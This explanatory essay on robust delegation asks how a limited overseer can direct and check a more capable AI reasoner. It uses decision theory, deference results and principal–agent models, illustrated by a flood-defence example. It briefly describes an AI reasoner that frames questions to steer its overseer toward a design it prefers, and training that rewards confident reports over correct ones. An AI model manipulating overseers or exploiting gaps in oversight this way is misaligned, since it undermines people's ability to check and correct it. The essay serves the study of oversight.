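# Can a limited overseer direct a more capable reasoner it cannot fully evaluate?

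## What it means to direct a reasoner you cannot fully evaluate

Robust delegation is the problem of how a limited agent, the overseer, can get a more capable agent, the reasoner, to reliably pursue the overseer's goals. The overseer sets the task and judges the result, and may be a person, a committee or a weak computer program. The reasoner may be an AI system, a later and smarter version of the overseer program or, in everyday cases, a human expert. An overseer that cannot redo the reasoner's work and compare the results has to rely on partial checks to decide what to believe and what to permit.

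### A city official and a flood defence

Suppose a city official has to protect a riverside district from flooding. She is an able administrator but has no training in hydrology. She asks a reasoner for a design and receives a budget, four hundred pages of justification, and drawings of an embankment with a movable gate.

She can check a good deal of this. She can add up the budget, see from the map that the embankment does not cut off the hospital, and compare the model's water level for the last big flood with the mark on the old bridge. She cannot check whether the model will be accurate for a storm larger than any on record, whether the clay under the embankment will stay firm after a week under water, or whether the reasoner passed over a cheaper and safer design. Waiting for a flood will not help much either. Suppose she orders protection against a flood that has a 1 per cent chance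 of happening each year. If the years are independent, the chance of no such flood during a thirty-year career is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74 per cent, so a sound embankment and a useless one would most likely look the same to her the whole time.

Decision theory has terms for describing the official's position. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly someone expects an event. The official and the reasoner can assign different probabilities to the same flood because they know different things. A utility is a number that expresses how good the chooser considers an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Under the standard theory, the chooser should pick the option with the highest expected utility.

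This example measures utility in money. A low embankment costs 40 million and a high one 90 million, and water coming over the top does 500 million of damage. The reasoner estimates the chance of this happening during the embankment's lifetime at 20 per cent for the low one and 2 per cent for the high one. The expected total cost is then 40 + 100 = 140 million for the low embankment and 90 + 10 = 100 million for the high one, so the high one is the better choice. If the reasoner had estimated 10 per cent for the low embankment, its expected total cost would have been 90 million, making it the better choice. The official can check all the arithmetic but cannot tell whether 10 or 20 per cent is correct.

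The gate needs a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to every observation an agent might make. "Close the gate whenever the upstream gauge reads above four metres" is a policy simple enough for the official to read and approve. Most policies are harder to read. With two actions and ten possible readings, there are 2^10, or 1,024, policies, and with forty readings there are over a trillion.

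### What the overseer lacks

An overseer who lacks computation knows how to do the work but cannot do enough of it. The official's staff might have time to simulate one storm but not ten thousand. An extreme case came in September 2026, when an OpenAI model proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company used roughly 10,000 AI agents at a cost in the "millions of dollars". No human team, however skilled, could match that volume of search.

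The official may instead lack information. The reasoner may have read soil borings and sensor logs that she never received, and she cannot find a fault in the borings if she sees only the summary. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, concludes that human review catches errors only when the reviewer observes the right layer of the process, trusts the system about as much as it deserves, and works to a recorded standard of accuracy.

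An overseer may also lack the skill to spot a mistake, even with enough time and the relevant documents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants saw a log of the agent's steps with summaries in between, and they missed small errors with large effects. The wordy display, which the researchers later redesigned, was probably part of the reason, but participants had the record in front of them.

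These shortages need different remedies. A faster computer makes up for missing computation, and access to the borings makes up for missing information. Neither remedy makes up for missing skill, and more documents may even overwhelm an unskilled overseer.

In practice an overseer often has all of them at once. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, contrasts narrow tools with general-purpose AI. A narrow tool performs a well-defined task and returns a score of known accuracy, and the official decides whether that score makes sense in a context she knows. A general-purpose system does the analysis as well. In the flood case, older software would have supplied a water level and the city's engineers would have done the rest, whereas the reasoner chooses the model, compares the options and drafts the recommendation. The paper calls it incoherent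 to expect both the full savings of automation and meaningful human review, because review takes the time and expertise that automation was meant to free. That seems right for the four hundred pages as a whole, but it is too strong for any part that can be checked with little time or expertise.

### What the overseer still controls

An overseer facing these shortages can still direct the reasoner in four ways: by designing the system, choosing the question, accepting or rejecting the answer, and rewarding the system in training. Different people may do these things. For example, a city official who buys access to a reasoner chooses the questions and decides whether to accept the answers, but she depends on how the developer designed and trained it.

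Design comes first and seems to be the strongest means of control, because the designer decides what the system can access and what goals it pursues. That control may weaken once the system is running and doing things the designer did not foresee.

An overseer can check more of an answer if she chooses the question well. "Design the best flood defence" leaves the official with little to test. She could instead ask for a design that costs under 90 million, keeps the water below the bridge mark in twelve named storms, and comes with a list of the assumptions that would change the recommendation if they were false. Rudich and Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, worked this way on a theorem about how fast a computer can split a number into its prime factors. They wrote a 13-line formal statement of the theorem and revised it to be as easy to audit as possible. The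 AI model Claude Opus 5.5 then produced a proof of about 35,000 lines. The two researchers did not read the proof. They checked it with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical argument.

The official's simplest means of control is to accept or reject a design, but if she rejects every one, the flood risk remains. How much caution is worthwhile depends partly on whether she can undo the decision. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list reversibility among the features of a task that should govern how it is delegated, along with verifiability, the difficulty and cost of validating the outcome. The embankment calls for more caution than the gate's closing rule, because the city can rewrite the rule next year but cannot easily move the embankment. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) holds that authority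 should not pass to an AI agent merely because it forecasts the results of a choice more accurately than the human engineers do. Likewise, the official remains accountable to the district for how she balances safety, cost and the view of the river, even if the AI understands the hydrology better than she does.

Reward works more slowly. During training, a developer scores the system's outputs and adjusts the system so that high-scoring kinds of output become more common. The scores can reflect only what the scorer can perceive. If the scorers like clear, confident engineering reports, training will produce them, whether or not the reports are right that the clay will hold.

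### The problem from both sides

The term robust delegation comes from *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017), which uses it for a cluster of problems about how a limited agent might get a more powerful one to do what it wants. Garrabrant observed that the limited agent starts out in control because it gets to design the other, but that this control is hard to keep. In most applications, the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI.

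Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, sharpened the definition by treating the problem as a special kind of principal–agent problem. In the ordinary kind, which economists have studied at length, a principal gives a task to an agent with different motives, as when an owner hires a manager who cares more about expanding the company than about its profit. In the special kind, the principal also decides exactly what the agent will be, and the agent is much more intelligent than the principal, so each can seem to hold all the power. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to royal succession and to founding an organisation that should keep to its purpose after its founders have gone.

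"Embedded Agency" traces the difficulty to two facts. The principal may not fully understand its own goals, so it cannot specify them exactly. Delegation is also useful only if the successor acts with some independence and learns things the principal does not know. Malice is therefore a small part of the worry. The larger problem is that "we don't even know what it means not to be" malicious.

The overseer has to judge how trustworthy a more capable reasoner is. The other side of the problem gets less attention but may be just as hard, because the reasoner must respect goals that it can see are incomplete or inconsistent, in situations the overseer cannot understand. Demski and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine helping a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, or it may want something defined in terms that make no sense. A helper could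 also make it seem to want almost anything by choosing the right questions.

The official has told the reasoner that she wants no flooding, no wall that blocks the view and no rise in taxes, but its calculations show that she cannot have all three. She will choose the wall if it asks whether she would risk lives for a view, but she may not if it asks whether she would wall off the river because of one storm in several centuries. A reasoner that wants to serve her still has to decide which answer to count, and one that prefers a particular design could ask whichever question leads her to approve it.

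Researchers working on practical methods use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that should keep supervision reliable when the supervised system outperforms its supervisor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which focused on making good use of limited human oversight in training. A 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues shifted the focus to systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits* reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

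### Checking and producing

A limited overseer has a chance because judging an answer can take less ability than finding it. Factoring shows this most clearly. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number, the product of two primes that its makers kept secret. In September 2026, Weis published both factors in *RSA-896* (2026), having found them with Claude. Anyone can check the factors without knowing how they were found, because any computer can multiply them and compare the result with RSA-896. A reader can also check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, the product of those is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. This test would expose most slips, but a forger could easily pick two numbers that pass it. Finding the factors is much harder. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reported that for RSA-250, a smaller number in the same series, the record-setting team of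 2020 needed 2,700 years of processor time spread over tens of thousands of machines.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) connects this asymmetry to two older ones. Psychologists distinguish recalling a name from recognising it, and computer scientists distinguish finding a solution from checking one, which is the subject of the P versus NP problem. The paper also cites cases in which AI models produce good work that they cannot reliably judge, so checking is often easier than producing, but not always.

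*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check, such as substituting a solution back into its equation, takes a small, fixed amount of work and little insight. An unbounded check, such as deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve is the right model of some growth process, takes roughly as much competence as building the model, and often more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. Checking the official's budget sum is bounded, but checking an answer to her question about a storm larger than any on record is unbounded.

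Changing the format of an argument can sometimes turn an open-ended check into a finite one. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians had confirmed the steps with several proof-checking programs. No person had understood the argument. People trusted the checking programs, which the AI did not write, and their own reading of the theorem's statement. This is evidence against an objection made some months earlier in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), that formal proofs too long for human inspection force people to trust the very AI system they are trying to evaluate.

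*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim an author makes in words, the artefact a computer runs, and the verdict it returns. A good tool guarantees that the verdict follows from the artefact, but not that the artefact matches the claim. For the Riemann proof, Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists the match between the formal and informal statements among the things the Lean community confirmed. The theorem is so famous that the community had a standard formal statement to work from. An official using a simulation to assess flood risk has no such standard. Her claim is that the district will stay dry, her artefact is the simulation, and her verdict is "no overtopping in ten thousand runs". That verdict can be correct about the simulation but wrong about the river. Interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier puts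 random questions to a powerful prover, widen the range of claims a limited party can test, but they also require a precise statement to start from.

### Why trust in human experts does not simply carry over

People already rely on doctors and engineers whose work they cannot judge, and mostly they are right to. A patient who cannot audit her surgeon's decisions relies on other surgeons to read the notes when something goes wrong. A court can award damages, a licensing board can end a career, and the hospital has a record of several hundred similar operations. Her trust rests far more on these checks than on her own. Similarly, an official who hires an engineering firm can pay a second firm to review the drawings, hold the first firm liable, and visit embankments that the first firm built twenty years ago.

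Each of these supports weakens when the expert is a reasoner stronger than any available human. Its peers are other AI systems, perhaps closely related ones. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that if the checker and the doer share failure modes, they make the same errors, and true reliability can fall while the measured share of verified work looks stable. Courts can still hold the developer or the city responsible, but the reasoner has no licence that could be revoked. Its track record comes mostly from tasks that somebody was able to check, so it is weak evidence about tasks that nobody can. Under a demanding standard that philosophers call total trust, whenever you learn that an adviser expects a quantity to be at least some value, you come to expect at least that value too, whatever the quantity and the value. A good score on past floods is not enough to justify the official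 in trusting the reasoner to that degree.

The volume of a reasoner's work also makes it harder to oversee. An engineering firm might deliver one design in a season, while a reasoner could deliver hundreds in an afternoon. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* models AI labour as growing with computing power while human oversight does not, and concludes that the share of work humans can verify shrinks towards zero. This result depends on checking remaining laborious. Checking now takes very little effort in formal mathematics, but for embankments on wet clay it still takes an engineer and a drilling rig.

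## When it is rational to hand over a decision

Once the reasoner has recommended the high embankment, the official can treat the recommendation as evidence, revise her opinion and choose for herself, or she can let the reasoner choose. Philosophers who study deference, meaning how a person's opinions should follow those of someone better informed, have found that these two options are closely linked. On one account, deferring to an adviser's opinions means being willing to let the adviser decide.

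### Experts and gurus

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, begins with a weather forecaster. He defers to her completely about the weather, so if he learns that she gives rain a probability of 60 per cent, he does the same. Elga's term for an adviser whom someone follows in this way is an expert. Let P stand for the probabilities of the person taking advice, P′ for probabilities the adviser might turn out to have, and H for any claim on the topic. A vertical bar means "given that". The person treats the adviser as an expert if, for every H and P′,

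$$P(H \mid \text{the adviser has } P') = P'(H).$$

This rule goes wrong when the person taking advice knows something relevant that the adviser does not. Suppose Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain, and the forecaster, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent. That is too low, but her opinion still tells him something about the weather. He should adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga's term for an adviser in this second role is a guru. With X for the extra information, the rule becomes

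$$P(H \mid \text{the adviser has } P') = P'(H \mid X).$$

Suppose the official knows that the city will drain an upstream reservoir next spring, and the reasoner does not. She doesn't know how much this changes the flood risk, but she can tell the reasoner and adopt its new estimate. This works only for knowledge that she recognises as relevant and can put into words.

Both rules require complete confidence in the adviser's judgement, which Elga thinks is rarely reasonable. If his forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. He adds that even a perfect adviser does not deserve absolute trust, because people should not be certain that they can identify good advisers. Both problems are worse for a limited overseer. Some true conclusions of a much more capable reasoner may look as absurd to her as the eggplant forecast, and she is probably worst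 at judging advisers in the subjects where their ability most exceeds hers.

### Trusting an adviser with every decision

The expert rule also fails when the adviser is modest, meaning that she is not certain her own probabilities are the ones to follow. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues explain why in *Deference Done Better* (2021). Suppose the adviser is 70 per cent sure that her probabilities are the right ones to follow. Someone who learns that this is true becomes 100 per cent sure of it, so the two disagree about at least this claim. Under an amended rule, similar to Elga's guru rule, the person adopts the opinion the adviser would have after learning the same fact.

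This amendment is too permissive. Dorst and colleagues describe an adviser who always assigns 80 per cent probability to whichever of two possibilities is false. The amended rule permits deference even to her, because she too would know the truth if she learned which probabilities she held. Anyone who let her place their bets would still lose every time.

Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference through decisions. Someone defers to an adviser if, in every possible decision problem, she expects the adviser's choice to turn out at least as well as any option she could pick herself. They prove that this holds exactly when she totally trusts the adviser. In symbols, for every quantity X and every number t,

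$$E_{\text{own}}[X \mid E_{\text{adviser}}(X) \ge t] \ge t,$$

where E stands for an expected value.

The first half of the proof starts from a quantity on which trust fails, such as the value of a building project. Suppose that if the official learned that the adviser expects the project to be worth at least 10 million, she would expect it to be worth only 8 million. Suppose also that she must choose between the project and a sure payment just under 10 million. The adviser would take the project in exactly the cases where he expects at least 10 million, and in those cases the official would rather have the payment, so she should keep this decision. For the other half, Dorst and colleagues start from any decision that she should keep and construct a quantity on which trust fails.

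A person can trust an adviser's probability for every claim and still expect to lose by letting the adviser decide. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possible states of the world, which a person considers 17, 56 and 27 per cent likely. She trusts the adviser's probability for every claim about them. Whichever state is actual, the adviser accepts a gamble that pays 29 in the first state but loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. By her own probabilities, that gamble loses 0.26 on average.

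Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give a small example in which total trust does hold. The world is in state a or state b, and the overseer gives each a probability of 0.5. The adviser's probabilities depend on the truth:

| True state | Adviser's probability for a | Adviser's probability for b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 |

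The overseer must choose between a bet on a, which pays 1 in state a and loses 1 in state b, and a bet on b, which does the reverse. If she chooses alone, either bet is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. In state a, the adviser expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from the bet on a and −0.6 from the bet on b, so he bets on a. In state b, he expects −0.8 from the bet on a and 0.8 from the bet on b, so he bets on b. He wins in either state, so delegation is worth 1. The overseer can rationally delegate without being able to predict his choice, because she knows how his opinions vary with the truth.

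Delegation does not always help. If the same adviser is offered a bet that pays 1 in state b and loses 10 in state a, then in state b he expects 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and refuses, missing a gain. The overseer would also have refused, so she is no worse off. Total trust guarantees only that handing over the decision never lowers her expected payoff.

### Different values

So far the adviser has wanted what the overseer wants. Herrmann and colleagues drop this assumption. They assume that the adviser is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the overseer might face any decision she can build by combining acts, such as "do this if the gauge passes four metres and otherwise do that". Under these and some more technical conditions, she should hand over every decision only if the adviser shares every strict preference she would have if she fully knew its beliefs and values. This condition is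 close to perfect alignment, and few real advisers could meet it.

Their example of a bet on rain shows how much easier it is to delegate one kind of decision. The overseer thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent. Somebody will offer her a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains, but she does not yet know x. Her adviser shares her values and will give rain a probability of either 60 or 40 per cent. She believes the adviser is far too cautious, and that it is certain to rain if the adviser gives 60 per cent and certain not to if it gives 40.

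Suppose a bet pays 1 if it rains, and an overseer thinks rain is as likely as not. She knows that her adviser's probability of rain is 60 per cent whenever it will rain and 40 per cent whenever it will not, but she does not know which it is now. She should let the adviser accept or refuse the bet, whatever the price. At a price of 0.50, she expects to gain nothing by choosing alone. The adviser accepts only when its probability is 60 per cent, so by delegating she gains 0.50 half the time, or 0.25 on average. Delegating helps her at every price between 0.40 and 0.60. At lower prices the adviser always accepts and at higher prices it always refuses, as she would have done herself. The two still disagree about some bets. At a price of 0.90, the adviser refuses even when its probability is 60 per cent, but the overseer would want to accept if she learned that probability, because she would then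 be certain of rain.

That disagreement causes her no loss until the range of bets widens. Suppose we add a bet on rain at a price of 0.90 that is void unless the adviser's probability is 60 per cent. Half the time the bet is void, and the other half it rains and the bet gains 0.10, so accepting is worth 0.05 on average. The adviser would refuse it, because at 60 per cent it expects to lose 0.30. The overseer should therefore make this decision herself. The proof of the theorem uses the same method to construct, from any disagreement, a decision on which she would lose by delegating. If she hands over every decision, she hands over these too, but a narrower range may contain none of them.

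Dorst and colleagues similarly point out that someone might defer to a forecaster on tomorrow's weather but not on whether to throw out last week's bananas. By the same reasoning, the official could let the reasoner operate the gate without letting it set the city's budget.

When values differ and the decision is of one known kind, the overseer has to weigh the adviser's knowledge against its bias. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can choose whether to open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, so opening it is worth 2 to her on average. Bob can look into another box and rule out one of the three values. If he shared her values, he would leave her box shut after ruling out the 8, and letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33.

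Suppose instead that opening the box is worth either 4 more to Bob than to Alice or 3 less, with equal probability, and she does not know which. If it is worth 4 more, Bob always opens it, so she gains nothing from his information. If it is worth 3 less, he opens it only when he has ruled out the −5, so he leaves shut some boxes that she would gain from opening. Alice's average falls to 1.92, slightly less than she would get by deciding for herself, so she should keep the decision. If the differences had been smaller than 1 in either direction, Bob would have chosen as she wished.

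### Different reach

Delegation may also change which decisions arise. Herrmann and colleagues call the options and situations open to an agent its reach. In their example, Alice has access to three boxes, with expected values of 2, 0 and −1.67 if opened. She leaves the last one shut, so a box chosen at random from the three brings her 0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs and values but also has access to two better boxes, worth 2.5 and 5. His five boxes bring an average of 1.9, so Alice would gain by delegating even if Bob charged her a fee of 1 each time.

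An overseer can gain by delegating even to an agent that tries to harm her, provided it can do enough that she can't. This happens when the worst of its options is better for her than the best of her own. But a wider range of options can also make her worse off. A reasoner with access to the city's accounts could find cheaper suppliers, and it could also commit the city to bad contracts, which an adviser who only writes reports could not do. An overseer who limits this access gives up some of the gain to rule out the worst losses.

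### Asking for advice and keeping the decision

An overseer who doubts the reasoner's aims may prefer to hear its advice and decide for herself. Economists have studied this arrangement since Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which models a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then acts. In the model's equilibria, where neither party can gain by changing strategy alone, a biased sender in effect reports only an interval that contains the truth. Under further assumptions, the best equilibrium becomes more informative as the parties' preferences grow closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem.

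Suppose the best height for the embankment is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres. Only a consultant knows it, and he always wants to build 1 metre higher than the official does. Each person's loss grows with the square of the difference between the height built and the height that person wants. If the official believed exact figures, the consultant would report a height 1 metre too high. Once she learned to subtract the extra metre, he would learn to add more.

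The most he can credibly tell her is whether the best height is above or below 3 metres. If he says "below", she builds 1.5 metres, and if he says "above", she builds 6.5. When the best height is exactly 3 metres, he would like 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5, so he has no reason to lie in either direction. With a bias of 20 centimetres, he could credibly tell her which of five intervals contains the best height, and with a bias of 2.5 metres or more, he could tell her nothing. This limit comes from his motives, so it would remain even if she understood every word he said.

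Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared asking such an adviser with letting him decide, and found that the principal should delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. In the embankment example, if the official lets the consultant decide, he always builds 1 metre too high, a squared error of 1. If she decides after hearing his coarse report, the average squared error is about 3.1, and if she ignores him and builds 5 metres, it is about 8.3. Delegation remains the best of the three until his bias reaches almost 2.9 metres.

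Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. An adviser who expects a veto has reason to propose something the principal will accept, so his proposal reveals less of what he knows. This counts against relying on the official's power to reject a finished design.

A right to decide is in any case worth little to someone who lacks the knowledge to use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal finds out with probability E which project suits her best, and that project is worth B to her. Her agent finds out with probability e which project suits him best, and on average his favourite is worth αB to her, where α is at most 1. Leaving aside the cost of her own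 investigation, she can expect

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\alpha B \quad \text{if she keeps formal authority, and}$$

$$e\alpha B + (1-e)\,EB \quad \text{if she delegates it.}$$

If nobody's effort changes, a principal gains Ee(1 − α)B by keeping the right to decide instead of handing it to the agent. Here E and e are the probabilities that the principal and the agent are informed, α is the probability that the agent's preferred project is also the principal's, and B is the value to the principal of her preferred project. The right therefore matters only when both are informed and want different projects. Suppose B is 100, e is 0.9 and α is 0.6. A principal who understands half of her decisions gains 18 from the right to decide, while one who understands 2 per cent gains 0.72. When she is uninformed, she approves whatever the agent proposes, because she might pick something worse herself. Aghion and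 Tirole describe how overloaded managers end up in this position.

In the model, an agent investigates less if he expects his principal to overrule him. Delegation therefore encourages effort, but this benefit may not carry over to an AI system, which has no obvious private reason to save effort. The result about uninformed principals seems to carry over, with one exception that Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote. If one of the possible projects would harm the principal, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her evidence she can verify that rules this project out. The official could likewise withhold her signature until the reasoner had shown, in a form she could check, that the embankment would not push floodwater towards the hospital.

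The principal can also choose arrangements between keeping a decision and handing it over entirely. In contingent delegation, which Aghion and Tirole discuss, the agent may start without approval, and the principal can stop the work later but takes some loss by doing so. She therefore intervenes only when the harm is large enough to justify that loss. This would suit the gate's closing rule better than the embankment, because the city can rewrite the rule.

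The official could also let the reasoner choose from a shortened list. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this approach, with people in the roles of manager and worker. Only the worker knew the circumstances that determined which of three projects was best. Usually both wanted the same project, but in one situation project A was best for the manager and project C for the worker, with B as a compromise. With the experiment's payoffs and a 60 per cent chance that interests agreed, the manager's expected payoff was 60 if the worker chose freely, 64 if only A was allowed, and 70 if only C was excluded. An overseer in this position needs to know which option the other party would misuse, but not which project is best.

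When conflict became more likely, managers who delegated shortened the list, as the theory predicts. However, how often managers delegated rather than asked for advice did not consistently rise or fall with how well interests agreed. Advice was also more informative than standard theory predicts, because workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when they conflicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few credulous managers may be enough to make honest messages worthwhile even for calculating workers. This is encouraging for people who take advice from other people, but it is weak evidence about AI reasoners.

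### What the overseer would have to know

These theorems assume that the overseer has detailed beliefs about her adviser, which a limited overseer may not have. To check total trust, the official needs a probability for each state of the world and the probabilities the reasoner would hold in that state. In the two-state example, three numbers are enough. With ten yes-or-no facts about the clay, the storms and the gate, there are 1,024 states, and describing what the reasoner would believe in each takes over a million numbers. She would then have to work out what those numbers imply, which is the kind of computation she needed the reasoner for.

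The economic results need less detail, but Dessein's assumes that both sides know the adviser's bias. Herrmann and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for AI systems, and it matters a great deal. Suppose the official thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the consultant would get the height wrong by 8 metres instead of 1. The average squared error from delegating then rises from 1 to about 10.5, which is worse than ignoring him. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that when an adviser's bias depends on facts only he knows, either delegating to him or just taking his advice can be better.

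Herrmann and colleagues concede that real people and AI systems rarely behave like the ideal reasoners in their model. They still regard the results as a benchmark that people can adjust for their own limitations, and as a lower bound on the difficulty of alignment. If handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment when both parties are rational and well understood, it should be no easier with an opaque system.

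The lower bound is a plausible argument, though not a theorem, and a good one against letting a reasoner decide everything. It does not show that a particular delegation is safe. To judge that, the overseer needs estimates of accuracy, bias and reach, which a benchmark does not supply.

However, the overseer may not need many estimates if the decision is narrow enough. If she knows only that the adviser picks the winning one of the two bets with probability p, delegation is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it beats choosing alone whenever p is above one half. She can estimate p from the adviser's track record. Dorst and colleagues prove a related result for a single quantity, such as next week's rainfall. They show that totally trusting an adviser about that quantity is equivalent to expecting the adviser's estimate to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.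 An overseer can score past rainfall forecasts without knowing how the forecaster made them.

Herrmann and colleagues propose learning when to delegate by trying it repeatedly and comparing the results. They also warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. If a right choice gains 1 and a wrong one loses 500, delegation beats doing nothing only when p is above 99.8 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident of that from experience alone, the official would need to see about 1,500 right choices in a row, which would take fifty years at thirty gate decisions a year. A simulator could produce that record in an afternoon, but she would then have to judge whether the simulated river behaves like the real one.

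## Choosing in advance how better reasoning will be used

An overseer who cannot judge a reasoner's conclusions when they arrive can still decide beforehand what to do with each of them. The official does this when she approves the gate's closing rule before she knows how high the river will rise. Decision theorists have found cases in which deciding in advance is better than waiting, even though whoever decides later knows more. In these cases, somebody predicts how the better-informed agent will behave and acts on that prediction.

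### Paying after the coin has landed

The best-known case is counterfactual mugging. In the version in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Omega, which can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads and, if so, gives it $100. The agent knows these rules. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

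An agent that reasons from what it now knows refuses, because paying costs 10 dollars and brings nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

$$\tfrac12(-10)+\tfrac12(100)=45$$

dollars on average and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, so the same agent would gladly have signed a contract to pay. An updateless agent needs no contract. It chooses by the policy that looks best from its starting beliefs, not by what looks best after an observation, so it hands over the 10 dollars even though it knows that the coin landed heads.

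Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is sometimes wrong. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability r, whichever kind of agent it faces. An agent that would pay then expects −5 + 50r dollars, and one that would refuse expects 50 − 50r dollars, so paying is better whenever r is above 0.55.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a case with a more familiar motive. A researcher has copied the source code of a share-trading program and can predict what it will do. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program at least 150 million dollars each unless the program pays him 100 million within a day. Once the virus is out, paying is the cheaper option for the program. But the researcher will release it only if he is quite sure of being paid, so he releases it against a program that would pay and not against one that would refuse.

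Soares and Fallenstein argue that a clever program that noticed this weakness would repair it only partly. A program that judges its options by what they cause would rewrite itself to refuse any blackmailer who might later read its new code. But it would see no reason to refuse one who had already copied the old code, because nothing it does now can change that copy. The first designer therefore has to get the program's way of judging options right, however capable the program later becomes.

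### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, or UDT, in 2009 and corrected it in 2010. Demski and colleagues give a formula for each version. Let p be the agent's starting probabilities, u its utility, o an observation, A_o the actions available after that observation, π* the agent's own policy and Π the set of all policies. The expression "arg max" picks out whichever option makes the quantity after it largest. UDT 1.0 chooses a response to one observation at a time:

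$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_{a\in A_o} E_p[u \mid \pi^*(o)=a].$$

UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} E_p[u \mid \pi^*=\pi].$$

In both formulas the agent calculates expected utility from p and never from probabilities revised in the light of o.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 differ when two of the agent's choices have to fit together. Suppose somebody asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second time, and asks again. Green both times earns 10 dollars, red both times earns 5, and a mixture earns nothing. Under UDT 1.0, the agent guesses its other choice. If it thinks that choice is red with probability q, then pressing red is worth 5q and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is above two thirds. An agent that starts with that expectation earns 5 dollars. Under UDT 1.1, the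 agent compares all four combinations of choices and presses green both times.

An official runs the same risk by separately approving the rules for two floodgates that help only if both close. UDT 1.1 addresses this by considering every combination of responses in one enormous calculation, which Demski and colleagues regard as infeasible for any powerful agent.

### When the later self is also the better reasoner

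The agent in these examples learns only facts about the world, such as how a coin landed. It has known from the start everything that follows from what it knows. Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* points out that this assumption helps a great deal, because an agent that can already do every calculation is as powerful at the beginning as it will ever be. It can work out a policy once and hand control to later selves that are simple enough for it to understand, because they follow the policy without thinking.

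Real reasoners also face logical uncertainty. They can be unsure what follows from things they already know because they have not done the computation. Suppose Omega uses a distant binary digit of pi instead of the coin. An agent that has not calculated the digit gives each value a probability of one half, so it has the same reason to adopt a policy of paying as it did with the coin. Its later selves will have calculated more, so they will be better reasoners as well as better informed.

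The early agent cannot list every conclusion the later agent might reach and choose a response to each. It can only choose a program for the later agent to run, and it cannot foresee what a powerful program will do. Garrabrant concludes that the early agent has to defer to a stronger agent it does not understand, so it is in the position of a limited overseer. Whatever stays in control must be simple enough for the early agent to follow and still able to direct the later one.

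Even in a small case, an agent cannot list every policy for using its later reasoning and compare them. Suppose it must choose between two actions, ten mathematical statements bear on the choice, and its later self will have proved or refuted each of them. There are 1,024 possible sets of results, and a policy assigns one of the two actions to each set. The early agent would therefore have to compare 2^1,024 policies, a number with 309 digits, instead of two actions.

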